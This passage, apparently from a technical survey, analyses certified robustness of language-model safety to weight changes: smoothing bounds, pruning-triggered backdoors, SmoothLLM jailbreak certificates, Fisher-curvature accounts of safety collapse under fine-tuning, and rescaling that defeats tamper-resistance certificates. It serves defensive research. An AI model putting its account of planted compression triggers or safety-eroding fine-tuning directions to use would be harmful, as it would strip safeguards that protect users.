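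Both figures are right because the noise's length is spread over billions of directions, so it moves the model by only about 0.003 along any one direction fixed in advance. Suppose safety depended on a single direction, and the model answered safely until it had moved 0.0038 that way and unsafely beyond that. Noise would push the model past this threshold 10% of the time, giving a smoothed score of 0.9, which is the measured value. A deliberate change of 0.0038 in that direction would bring the model to the threshold. The measured score cannot rule out such a model, so no valid bound based on that score alone can guarantee a radius larger than 0.0038.

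A model can therefore survive large random changes to its weights and still be extremely fragile to deliberately chosen ones. It may also be far sturdier than the worst case that fits the data. The gap between the length of the noise and the certified radius grows with the number of weights. At the same $\sigma$, a model with 100 times as many weights would be tested with noise ten times as long, but its certified radius would be no larger.

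Better test results would add little. If all 100,000 samples had been safe, the statistics would support a smoothed score of about 0.99995, and the strong bound would fall to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.012. Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed radius of 0.01, but with their smoothed score of 0.9, the bound guarantees only 0.02 at that distance.

Increasing the noise would increase the radius in proportion. Guaranteeing a score of 0.5 at a distance of 1, starting from 0.9, would require $\sigma$ to be about 0.78, but noise of 0.006 already reduces this model's coding score to zero. An appendix to the paper gives the value for the worked example as 0.03, but the right value is probably 0.003, because 0.03 is also above the level that reduces the score to zero.

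### What smoothing leaves uncovered

The guarantee applies only if the operator adds random noise to the weights before the model answers, and an attacker who has fine-tuned a downloaded model has no reason to do so. Scores with and without noise can differ widely, as the invented model A shows. If we move its weights to the center of its small pit, the model scores 0.05 without noise. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ lands inside the pit only about 0.5% of the time, so the noisy version scores about 0.985 if the score is 0.99 everywhere else. The smoothed score barely changes, even though the model people would run is dangerous.

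Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator could draw the noise once and use that single copy, and they cite a theorem that its score will be close to the average. But the theorem applies only if there is a limit on how fast the raw score changes with the weights, and a score made up of 0-or-1 judgments has no such limit because it jumps. They also observe that one copy does about as well as many, which is useful evidence but not part of the proof.

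A smoothed score is also an average over a benchmark. A score of 0.9 might mean that every prompt gets a safe answer nine times in ten, or that a tenth of the prompts fail every time. The same mathematics works for a single prompt, so a developer could certify prompts one by one, but the certificates would not cover prompts outside the test.

Finally, the bound covers only models inside a ball, and nobody knows how far fine-tuning will move a model until it is over. By then, a tester who has the new model can test it directly. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could force every update to stay inside the ball, and Chen and colleagues propose a similar limit to stop models from forgetting what they have learned. However, every fine-tune whose distance they measured moved the model further than 0.01, so keeping updates inside the ball would rule out training as people now do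 it.

Smoothing can also apply to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies a classifier against an adversary who changes some of the labels in its training set. The guarantee covers only training that the defender carries out, so it doesn't help against someone who takes the finished model and trains it further.

### Confidence divided by sensitivity

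A radius for the unmodified model, without noise, can come from two other quantities: how confident the model is and how sensitive its outputs are to the weights. A classifier computes a score called a logit for each class and picks the highest. The margin $\gamma$ (gamma) is the lead of the correct class over the runner-up. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the logits with respect to the weights, for one fixed input. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, proved that a change of length $\|\delta\|$ can alter the answer only if

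$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|$$

Any change shorter than $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}L)$ is therefore harmless for that input. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the change can lower one logit and raise another at the same time.

For a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, tested on one picture, the margin was 2.55 and $L$ was about 564, which gives a radius of $2.55/(1.414 \times 564) \approx 0.0032$. This is close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, but the two networks differ too much in size and task for a meaningful comparison.

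Evans and Tanner wanted to know when compression could set off planted behavior. They had trained the classifier to label pictures correctly at full precision and to give a chosen wrong answer to pictures with a special mark once someone pruned it. Pruning saves memory by setting the smallest weights to zero. They then pruned the network by increasing amounts and followed one picture:

| Weights removed | Length of the change | Largest fall in margin the bound allows | Margin after pruning |
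|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10% pruning, the largest possible fall is smaller than the margin, so the answer cannot change. The guarantee no longer holds at 11%, but the answer changes only at 17%, when the weights have moved almost 30 times the certified radius. The bound has to allow for the most damaging direction, and pruning moved the weights in a much less damaging one.

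How loose the bound is depends partly on which layers change. If only the last layer changes, the bound is exact, meaning a change of that length in the right direction makes the two logits equal. Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for the smallest effective change to any single layer, provided the later layers are invertible near the point in question. In a five-layer test network, the formula gave 0.104 for the fourth layer, and the smallest effective change that training found was 0.110.

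The figure for ResNet18 is not fully proven, because Evans and Tanner estimate $L$ as the steepest slope at the original weights, while the theorem needs the steepest slope anywhere between the original weights and the changed ones. If the network is more sensitive a short distance away, the true radius is smaller than 0.0032. They present the 10% threshold as valid for this picture and this estimate, which is fair.

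Low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one built from fewer components, can also set off planted behavior. Reducing the last layer of another image classifier from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the hidden trigger's success rate from 10.1% to 96.2%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. In the language model Phi-2, pruning 20% of the weights raised the trigger's success rate from 32.0% to 99.3%, but accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 90.0% to 64.5%. A tester would have had a fair chance of noticing the trigger before pruning and the lost accuracy afterward.

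For Phi-2, the bound suggested that reducing the rank from the full 2,560 to about 2,100 would leave the answers unchanged on the samples tried, and a less cautious estimate put the limit near 1,900. These estimates are useful to an operator who wants to compress a model from an unfamiliar source. But each covers only one sample, and for a language model the samples are short answers to questions, not whole conversations.

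### Giving each weight its own limit

Rounding changes each weight only slightly. A box describes this better than a ball because it lets each weight change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows how to certify such a box.

A simple case has one layer and two inputs, with values 1 and 2. The correct class has weights 0.4 and 0.3, so its logit is 1.0. A rival class has weights 0 and 0.1, so its logit is 0.2. If each weight can change by up to $\varepsilon$, each logit can change by at most $\varepsilon \times (1 + 2) = 3\varepsilon$. The correct class stays ahead as long as $1.0 - 3\varepsilon > 0.2 + 3\varepsilon$, so the certified limit is about 0.133. Rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap between permitted values, so rounding with a gap of up to 0.26 cannot change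 this answer.

Deeper networks put a nonlinear step between layers, usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Weng and colleagues enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, carry the resulting limits forward layer by layer, and search for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the correct class is still guaranteed to score highest. They use the certified limits to choose a rounding scheme that harms the network less. When several layers change at once, the errors multiply and the method uses cruder intervals instead.

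*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that needs no search. If each weight in one layer changes by up to $\varepsilon$, the margin falls by at most $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the activations entering that layer, times a measure of the size of each later layer. In the one-layer example, the formula gives 0.133 again. With 30 further layers that can each double a disturbance, it includes a factor of $2^{30}$, about a billion, and the certified limit becomes too small to be useful. Tsai and colleagues use the formula mainly as a penalty during training, where it can help even if the limit it proves is far too cautious.

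A box certificate for a large language model would be useful. If every weight of Qwen2.5-7B could change by up to 0.003, the corners of the box would be about 260 from the original model, as far away as the random noise. But the methods of Weng, Tsai and their colleagues apply to plain feedforward classifiers, and their bounds become looser as networks get deeper.

### Why nobody can expect an exact check

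Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which always determine whether a bad case exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. As of 2019, no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, even for changes to the input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that there is a deeper obstacle for changes to the weights.

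Verification is harder when the weights can vary. In the two-weight model $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$, the output is a straight line in $x$ if $a$ and $b$ are fixed, but a product of three unknowns if they can vary within a box. A ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear, and checking it over a range of inputs is co-NP-complete. This is hard in the worst case, but a counterexample can be confirmed quickly, and existing verification software is built for linear problems of this kind. Once the weights vary, the problem involves polynomial equations, and Wurm shows that deciding whether every network in a box is safe is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. The standard encoding for fixed weights cannot express this problem at a reasonable size unless two complexity classes that researchers treat as different are the same.

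The problem stays equally hard when the permitted change per weight shrinks as any fixed power of the number of weights. Even for networks without ReLUs or any other nonlinear step, where the usual questions about inputs have fast solutions, finding a bad set of weights in a box is as hard as solving polynomial systems.

The proof requires the network to use at least some weights in two places, and Wurm leaves open what happens without such sharing. Language models apply the same matrices at every position in the text, so the open case has little bearing on them. A more important limit is that hardness results concern the worst case. Assuming the standard conjectures, they rule out a fast method that settles every instance, but a particular model may be easy to check, and conservative methods such as layer-by-layer bounds remain possible. Smoothing avoids the obstacle by certifying an averaged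 model, which is an easier problem, and its certificates cover correspondingly small radii.

### Certificates for prompts

When a developer keeps the weights fixed and private, users can change only the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that smoothing has to be adapted for prompts because one cannot add Gaussian noise to words. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with others of similar meaning and takes the most common classification, which yields certificates against changes to a few words. Chen and colleagues try to convert their weight certificate into one for prompts by treating a swapped word as a small change to the model's first layer. Few swaps are small enough to qualify, and those that do include pairs such as "hi" with and without a leading space. Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis heuristic.

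Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. It runs outside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Its original certificate assumed that an attack string always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-weight models and found that the attacks' success fell gradually as more characters changed, without reaching zero. They replaced it with the weaker assumption that an attack string with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most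 $\varepsilon$.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 in each copy. They set $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The chance that at least 6 of the 24 changes fall in the attack string is about 0.978, so each copy resists with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.93$. With ten copies, the chance that at least half resist is above 99.9%, which exceeds their 95% target.

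This result depends on the 5% limit, which comes from a curve fitted to many attack strings, but the theorem requires the limit to hold for the particular string the attacker sends. If one string in twenty survived every change and the rest survived none, the average would still be 5%, and no number of copies would stop that one string. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense, and they note that another kind of attack needs a higher $k$. The only assumption Cohen and colleagues made about the attacker was a limit on the length of the change.

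Most changes to a prompt are not attacks. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) derive certificates for random changes, such as typing errors and altered formatting, in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. Their bound adds the average shift that these changes cause in an output to the spread around that average, and they reduce the average shift by correcting for it. They avoid smoothing because it runs the model several times per prompt and a smoothed model can be no more accurate than the original is on noisy inputs. Their certificates cover only tasks where the first word of the answer decides the result, so they do not extend to a long reply that becomes harmful halfway through.

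## What the curvature of the loss predicts about fine-tuning

A certified radius has to allow for the most damaging change of a given length, which is why the radii proved for language models are so small. Fine-tuning moves the weights along one path, which may do far less damage than the worst change of the same length. To estimate the damage, we need to know how sensitive the model's answers are to weight changes in each direction.

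### From a weight change to changed answers

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much less likely the model becomes, after a weight change $\delta$, to give the answers it gave before. It averages over a set of safety prompts and over the original model's answers to them:

$$D(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta+\delta}(y \mid x)\big]$$

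The divergence is zero when $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so the original model lies at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. For small changes, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[s\,s^\top\big], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. For a step of length $r$, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}cr^2$, where $c$ is the curvature in the direction of the step.

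Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, treat this divergence as the loss of safety. For simplicity, they assume that the original model already answers exactly as its developer wants. Without an assumption like this, a change that fixed a bad answer would also count as damage.

This safety loss is on a different scale from the safety score, but an inequality connects the two. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) use it in *SAFE-DRIFT* to show that, for a safety loss of $D$, the average probability of bad answers can rise by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If the loss is 0.02, for example, that probability can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

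### A random step and the worst step

Consider an invented model with 7 billion weights. Its safety loss has a curvature of 10,000 in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. A step of length 0.01 that lies entirely within the sensitive directions costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 0.5$$

A step in a random direction spreads its squared length evenly over all 7 billion directions, so on average only 100 parts in 7 billion fall on the sensitive ones. The expected loss is

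$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 \times \frac{100}{7 \times 10^9} \approx 7 \times 10^{-9}$$

The worst step's loss is 70 million times the random step's. By the inequality above, the worst step's loss of 0.5 allows the probability of bad answers to rise by up to 50 percentage points, while the random step's loss allows a rise of at most 0.006 points. If the formula held that far out, a random step would need a length of about 84 to produce the same loss as the worst step of length 0.01. The gap between the random noise and the certified radius for Qwen2.5-7B is of the same kind.

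Springer and colleagues prove more generally that the expected loss from a short random step is half the step's squared length times the average curvature over all directions. If fine-tuning on math problems were like a random step, it would almost never harm safety, yet it often does. They also cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. Fine-tuning must therefore move models in sensitive directions much more than chance would, either from the first step or later on.

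### How a harmless start can turn harmful

If the first training step already points partly into the sensitive directions, the distance moved into them grows in proportion to training time, and the loss grows as its square. Springer and colleagues are more interested in training that starts out harmless. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions, each with a curvature of at least $\lambda$ (lambda).
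- Initial orthogonality: at the start, the gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in those directions (at most a small $\varepsilon$).
- Curvature coupling: as the model moves, the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions. With $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the turning is $Hg$. Its component in the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of their curvature, has a length of at least $\gamma$ (gamma).

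After training time $t$, which is the number of steps times the step size, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

The term in $t$ avoids the sensitive directions, but the term in $t^2$ does not.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let $u$ and $v$ both start at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-u - uv$. Safety doesn't depend on $u$ but has a curvature of 10,000 in $v$. At the start, changing $v$ doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss, so training only increases $u$. Once $u$ is positive, increasing $v$ also lowers the loss, so $v$ begins to grow, at first as $t^2/2$, where $t$ is training time.

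| Training time | Change in $u$ | Change in $v$ | Safety loss | Largest rise in bad answers the loss allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0013 | 0.008 | 6 points |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 0.125 | 25 points |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.0201 | 2.01 | no limit |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. In general, the weighted drift into the sensitive directions is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$, and the loss is half the square of the drift:

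$$\text{safety loss} \ge \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4 - \text{corrections}$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is 100, and at $t = 0.1$ the leading term gives 0.125, as in the table. A fourth-power curve stays close to zero for a while and then climbs steeply. Springer and colleagues offer this as the reason safety can seem to hold during fine-tuning and then fail suddenly.

### What the proof leaves open

The degradation is inevitable only for a model and a dataset that meet all three parts of the condition, although Springer and colleagues call it "structurally inevitable". They did not compute the coupling $\gamma$ for any model, because calculating the second derivatives of a network with billions of weights takes too much computation. They also did not report the initial overlap $\varepsilon$ or track safety over the course of training, so they have no measured curve to support the fourth power.

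The bound also doesn't hold from the start of training, although the paper states it that way. The proof subtracts the effect of the small initial overlap, which matters most at the start, and a correction that may be as large as a constant times $t^3$. At $t = 0.01$, $t^3$ is 100 times $t^4$. The bound is therefore informative only if there is a period when the fourth-power term exceeds these corrections and the expansion is still accurate. The proof does not show that every model has such a period. It also supports $\gamma^2t^4$ rather than the paper's final formula, $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, which counts the curvature twice because $\gamma$ already includes it.

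The theorem describes training in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, while people fine-tune with finite steps, random batches and usually Adam. The main argument also assumes that the sensitive directions stay fixed. An appendix covers the case where they rotate as the weights change, but the result then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

Several defenses steer updates away from the sensitive directions, and Springer and colleagues conclude that these defenses give only temporary protection. That is true of a defense that checks only once, before training. In the two-weight example, such a check would find nothing to remove. But a defense that removed the $v$ component at every step would keep $v$ at zero throughout training, and the theorem would not apply. The per-step defense would become vulnerable if the sensitive directions changed during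 training, a case the main theorem does not cover.

### Testing the overlap on real models

Springer and colleagues ran their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They estimated the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix, from the gradients on 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe replies. To save memory, they compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. A few directions had much more curvature than the rest, as the low-rank part of the condition requires. Some of this follows from the method. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 directions with any curvature, so the evidence for low rank is how steeply the curvature falls off among those 100.

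They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an Overlap Score for each result:

$$\text{OS} = w^\top F\,w$$

Here $w$ is the weight change, compressed the same way as the gradients. The score is twice the loss that the quadratic formula predicts, so a high score means fine-tuning moved the model far in directions that matter for safety. To measure the actual damage, another model rated the answers to 520 AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

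| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
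| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to that of the openly harmful one, while the summaries, math problems and random Alpaca examples scored much lower. This is decent evidence that harmful fine-tuning moves models in the directions the Fisher matrix picks out. It isn't evidence for curvature coupling, because bad advice may well push a model in those directions from the first step.

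The score failed in two cases. Alpaca Top 100 consists of examples that earlier researchers chose because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. Training on it made LLaMA far more harmful than training on random Alpaca examples did, but its Overlap Score did not stand out clearly from those of the harmless datasets. A warning would be most useful for a dataset like this, whereas anyone reading the bad medical advice could see the problem without the score. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added too much noise or that Alpaca is too varied.

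The score's other failure was on LoRA, where it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. The paper suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not contain, or that the curvature coupling matters more for LoRA, but it tests neither explanation.

The paper also describes the score as a way to assess risk in advance from the dataset alone, but it calculates the score from the finished weight change, so the score is available before safety testing but not before training. The claim that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness is also slightly too strong, because LLaMA with LoRA had a harmfulness score of 1.10 after training on summaries or math, compared with 1.11 before.

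### How accurate the quadratic formula is

Most tests of the formula concern general ability, not safety. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned small language models with 60 million weights on computer code and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. They compared this with the formula's prediction, which is half the squared distance the weights moved times the curvature in the direction of movement. The prediction was close when the learning rate was small. At larger learning rates it was usually too high, so it worked as a rough upper limit on the damage.

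Versions of the formula that need less computation can err in the other direction. A diagonal Fisher matrix keeps one number per weight and ignores how changes to different weights combine. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught models new facts through weight changes small enough to disappear when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. They found that a budget for such changes, calculated from a diagonal Fisher matrix, was off by a factor of up to 383. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) explains that the diagonal version treats rounding errors as if they pushed the output up and down independently, so it underestimates their effect when many push the same way, however small the errors are. The paper also warns that a few rare answers can dominate the average, that the gradient calculation can become unstable at low numerical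 precision, and that the change can be too large for a quadratic formula.

Curvature can be misleading about rare outputs, which is a particular problem for safety. If a model gives an output with probability $p$, the curvature with respect to that output's log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is tiny. *The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (2026) gives the example of an output with probability 1/2048. Based on the curvature, a step of about 20 in the log-odds should produce a divergence of 0.1, but the true divergence is 12.6 because the step makes the output almost certain. In a well-aligned model, compliance with a dangerous request is a rare output, so the direction that leads to it can look flat at the model's starting weights.

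### Alignment can flatten the safety loss

Springer and colleagues describe alignment as concentrated in a few directions where the loss curves sharply. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that the directions are few, but found that alignment training makes the curvature smaller. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Before this training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured safety curvature, compared with 27% for a set of science questions. Both percentages count only the top 64 directions in each block of weights. The training reduced the largest curvature in most layers about 100-fold.

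The model had a flatter safety loss, but fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples still raised its attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%. The low curvature may partly reflect how confidently the model refused. The formula $p(1-p)$ gives a curvature of 0.25 for an output with a probability of 1/2, and about 1/500 of that for one with a probability of 1/2048. Training a model to refuse with near certainty can therefore flatten the loss without making the refusal harder to undo.

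Guo and colleagues measured the curvature again after fine-tuning on the 100 examples. It had fallen further in the middle layers but had risen 11.2-fold in the last layer's output projection, a matrix that writes the layer's result back into the model's running state. For science questions, the curvature in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning damages a late step that turns the recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

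The timing leaves the cause uncertain. The curvature estimate uses the gradients of the refusal answers, which tend to grow as refusals become less likely, so some of the sharpening may result from the lost refusals. That would not explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the contrast between the middle and late layers is better evidence that the late layers are special.

They also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing over complying. This is weak evidence about the last layer, because only a normalization and one matrix lie between that state and the output, so copying it would carry over almost any difference between two models. The smaller restoration from copying earlier layers is more informative, as is the finding that the fine-tuned model still contained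 a signal for refusal, outweighed by a stronger signal for compliance.

These findings complicate the theory of Springer and colleagues. If the curvature in a layer can rise 11-fold during a short fine-tuning run, a formula that uses the starting curvature may badly underestimate the damage. Guo and colleagues also place the damage in the late output projections, whereas Springer and colleagues found the highest overlap in the query and key matrices. The papers used different models and measured different things, so both could be right.

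An experiment by Guo and colleagues bears on whether fine-tuning that starts out harmless stays harmless. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar. Attack success rates were still 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With another ranking method, the least similar examples did more damage than random ones in one of the three versions. Curvature coupling would produce these results, but so would a small initial overlap with the sensitive directions. Low similarity to harmful gradients does not guarantee that an update avoids those directions.

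### Whether safety has directions of its own

Some defenses work only if the sensitive directions are few and matter little for anything else, so that a developer can block them without blocking useful learning. SafeLoRA, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes, uses the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version as the safety subspace. When a LoRA update strays too far from this subspace, SafeLoRA projects it back onto the subspace. *LSSF* (2026), another defense of this kind, includes a proof that a simplified weight matrix can keep the safety part of alignment and drop a part that suppresses general ability. The proof assumes that the dropped part has no effect on safety.

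Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math or harmful answers. Neither kind of update fell disproportionately into the alignment directions. Keeping only the part of an update in those directions preserved more of the gain in math or harmfulness than keeping an equally large random part. They concluded that these directions strongly influence behavior in general.

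Next they mixed 20% harmful examples into the math data and tried to filter out the harm. For Qwen-2.5 3B, unfiltered training raised math accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. With a projection that removed half of the directions, the scores were 0.65 and 1.69. The filter therefore removed about two-thirds of the math gain and just under 60% of the added harm. They also compared whole updates and found the largest overlap between the math and harmful updates. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since they would push safety in opposite ways along the same directions.

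This does not refute the low-rank part of the Alignment Instability Condition. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by how far training had moved the weights, while the Fisher matrix ranks directions by how strongly the outputs respond. Training can move the weights a long way in a direction that hardly affects the model's answers. The Fisher results also do not show that safety has its own separate directions. Springer and colleagues measured curvature only on safe answers. Guo and colleagues also measured it on science questions, but they compared only how concentrated the curvature was. Testing whether the safety and science directions coincide would address the dispute more directly than anything in the three papers.

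Some evidence suggests that a safety subspace can be useful even if it isn't exclusive to safety. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) started safety training inside a subspace built from features that distinguish aligned from unaligned examples. Features from the middle-to-deep layers worked better than features from shallow layers or all layers together. This shows that such a subspace is a good place to teach safety, but not that blocking changes to it would leave other learning intact. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) rewrites the weights to create a separation between the parts that matter for safety and those that adapt to a new task.

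Jung and colleagues avoid the need for a separate subspace by putting a price on each direction. They choose training examples that improve the task as much as possible while keeping the predicted divergence on a reference set of prompts within a budget. When the limits on both the divergence and the length of the update bind, the best small update is proportional to

$$-(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method avoids sensitive directions. With $\alpha = 100$, it shrinks movement in a direction with a curvature of 10,000 about 100-fold compared with movement in a flat one. In tests on code, medical questions, emotional support and instruction following, the method reduced unwanted changes while keeping competitive gains on the task. If the task gradient lies mostly in the sensitive directions,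 though, a tight budget also blocks much of the learning. The method also calculates $F$ and $g$ once, at the starting weights, so it does not account for a path that bends toward the sensitive directions later.

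## Why distance between weights depends on how a model is written

The certified radii and the curvature estimates above both measure a weight change by its length. But rewriting a model's weights without changing its behavior, as when $(1, 1)$ became $(10, 0.1)$ in the two-weight example, can shrink or stretch that length.

### The same network can be flat or sharp

This objection comes from a debate about why trained networks do well on new data. One popular explanation was flatness. Training tends to end near a minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A model was expected to handle new data better if the loss also stayed low in a wide region around that point than if the minimum was narrow and sharp. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common definitions of flatness depend on how the network is written.

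Their main argument concerns networks with ReLUs. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ changes nothing:

$$f(\alpha\theta_1,\ \theta_2/\alpha) = f(\theta_1,\ \theta_2)$$

The curvature of the loss does change, by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$ in the first layer's directions and $\alpha^2$ in the second layer's. One can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp by choosing $\alpha$, and in a deep network, sharp in many directions at once.

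Another definition of flatness uses the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly as low as at the minimum. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network, because the region extends without limit through equivalent versions of the network. The volume therefore can't show whether one minimum is flatter than another.

A third definition uses the highest loss within a ball of fixed radius, much as a worst-case neighborhood uses the lowest safety score. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length is less than the radius. The ball then includes a network whose first layer is all zeros, which gives the same answer to every input. In the two-weight example, the nearest network with a constant output is 1 away from $(1, 1)$ but only 0.1 away from $(10, 0.1)$.

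The usefulness condition would exclude a network that gives one answer to everything, but the radius would still depend on how the model is written. If we divide the first layer by 1,000 and multiply the second by 1,000, a ball of radius $r$ covers every first layer that used to lie within $1{,}000r$. So if some replacement for the first layer would make the model harmful but still useful, rescaling by a large enough factor puts the harmful model as close to the original as we like.

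A valid certificate still holds despite this. The radius of 0.0038 for Qwen2.5-7B applies to the weights that Chen and colleagues tested. Someone who rewrites the model before training it starts from different weights, and the guarantee does not extend to them.

Dinh and colleagues could not find the same problem in a measure that takes the highest loss only within a random subset of directions. However, some networks use weight normalization, which stores a weight vector as a length and a second vector used only for its direction. Lengthening the second vector leaves the outputs unchanged, but any fixed change to that vector then rotates it less. In these networks, even the random-subset measure can therefore be made arbitrarily low.

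Researchers have since proposed flatness measures that rewriting does not affect, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The objection still applies to the usual measures, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) raises it against a common one, the largest curvature. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds examples from artificial tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that flatter minima have tended to generalize better among the networks that ordinary training produces. Flatness may still be informative about those networks, but an attacker can rewrite them after training.

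### A ceiling on certificates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, apply the objection to recovery time, the number of training steps that bring a removed behavior back. Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the recovery time of a model with weights $\theta$ under a fixed attack. Let $\gamma(\theta)$ be any measurement that comes out the same for all equivalent versions of the model, such as a score computed from its outputs. A certificate $B$ based only on $\gamma$ gives every version the same guaranteed minimum, so it must be true of the version that recovers fastest:

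$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \min_{\theta' \text{ equivalent to } \theta} \tau(\theta')$$

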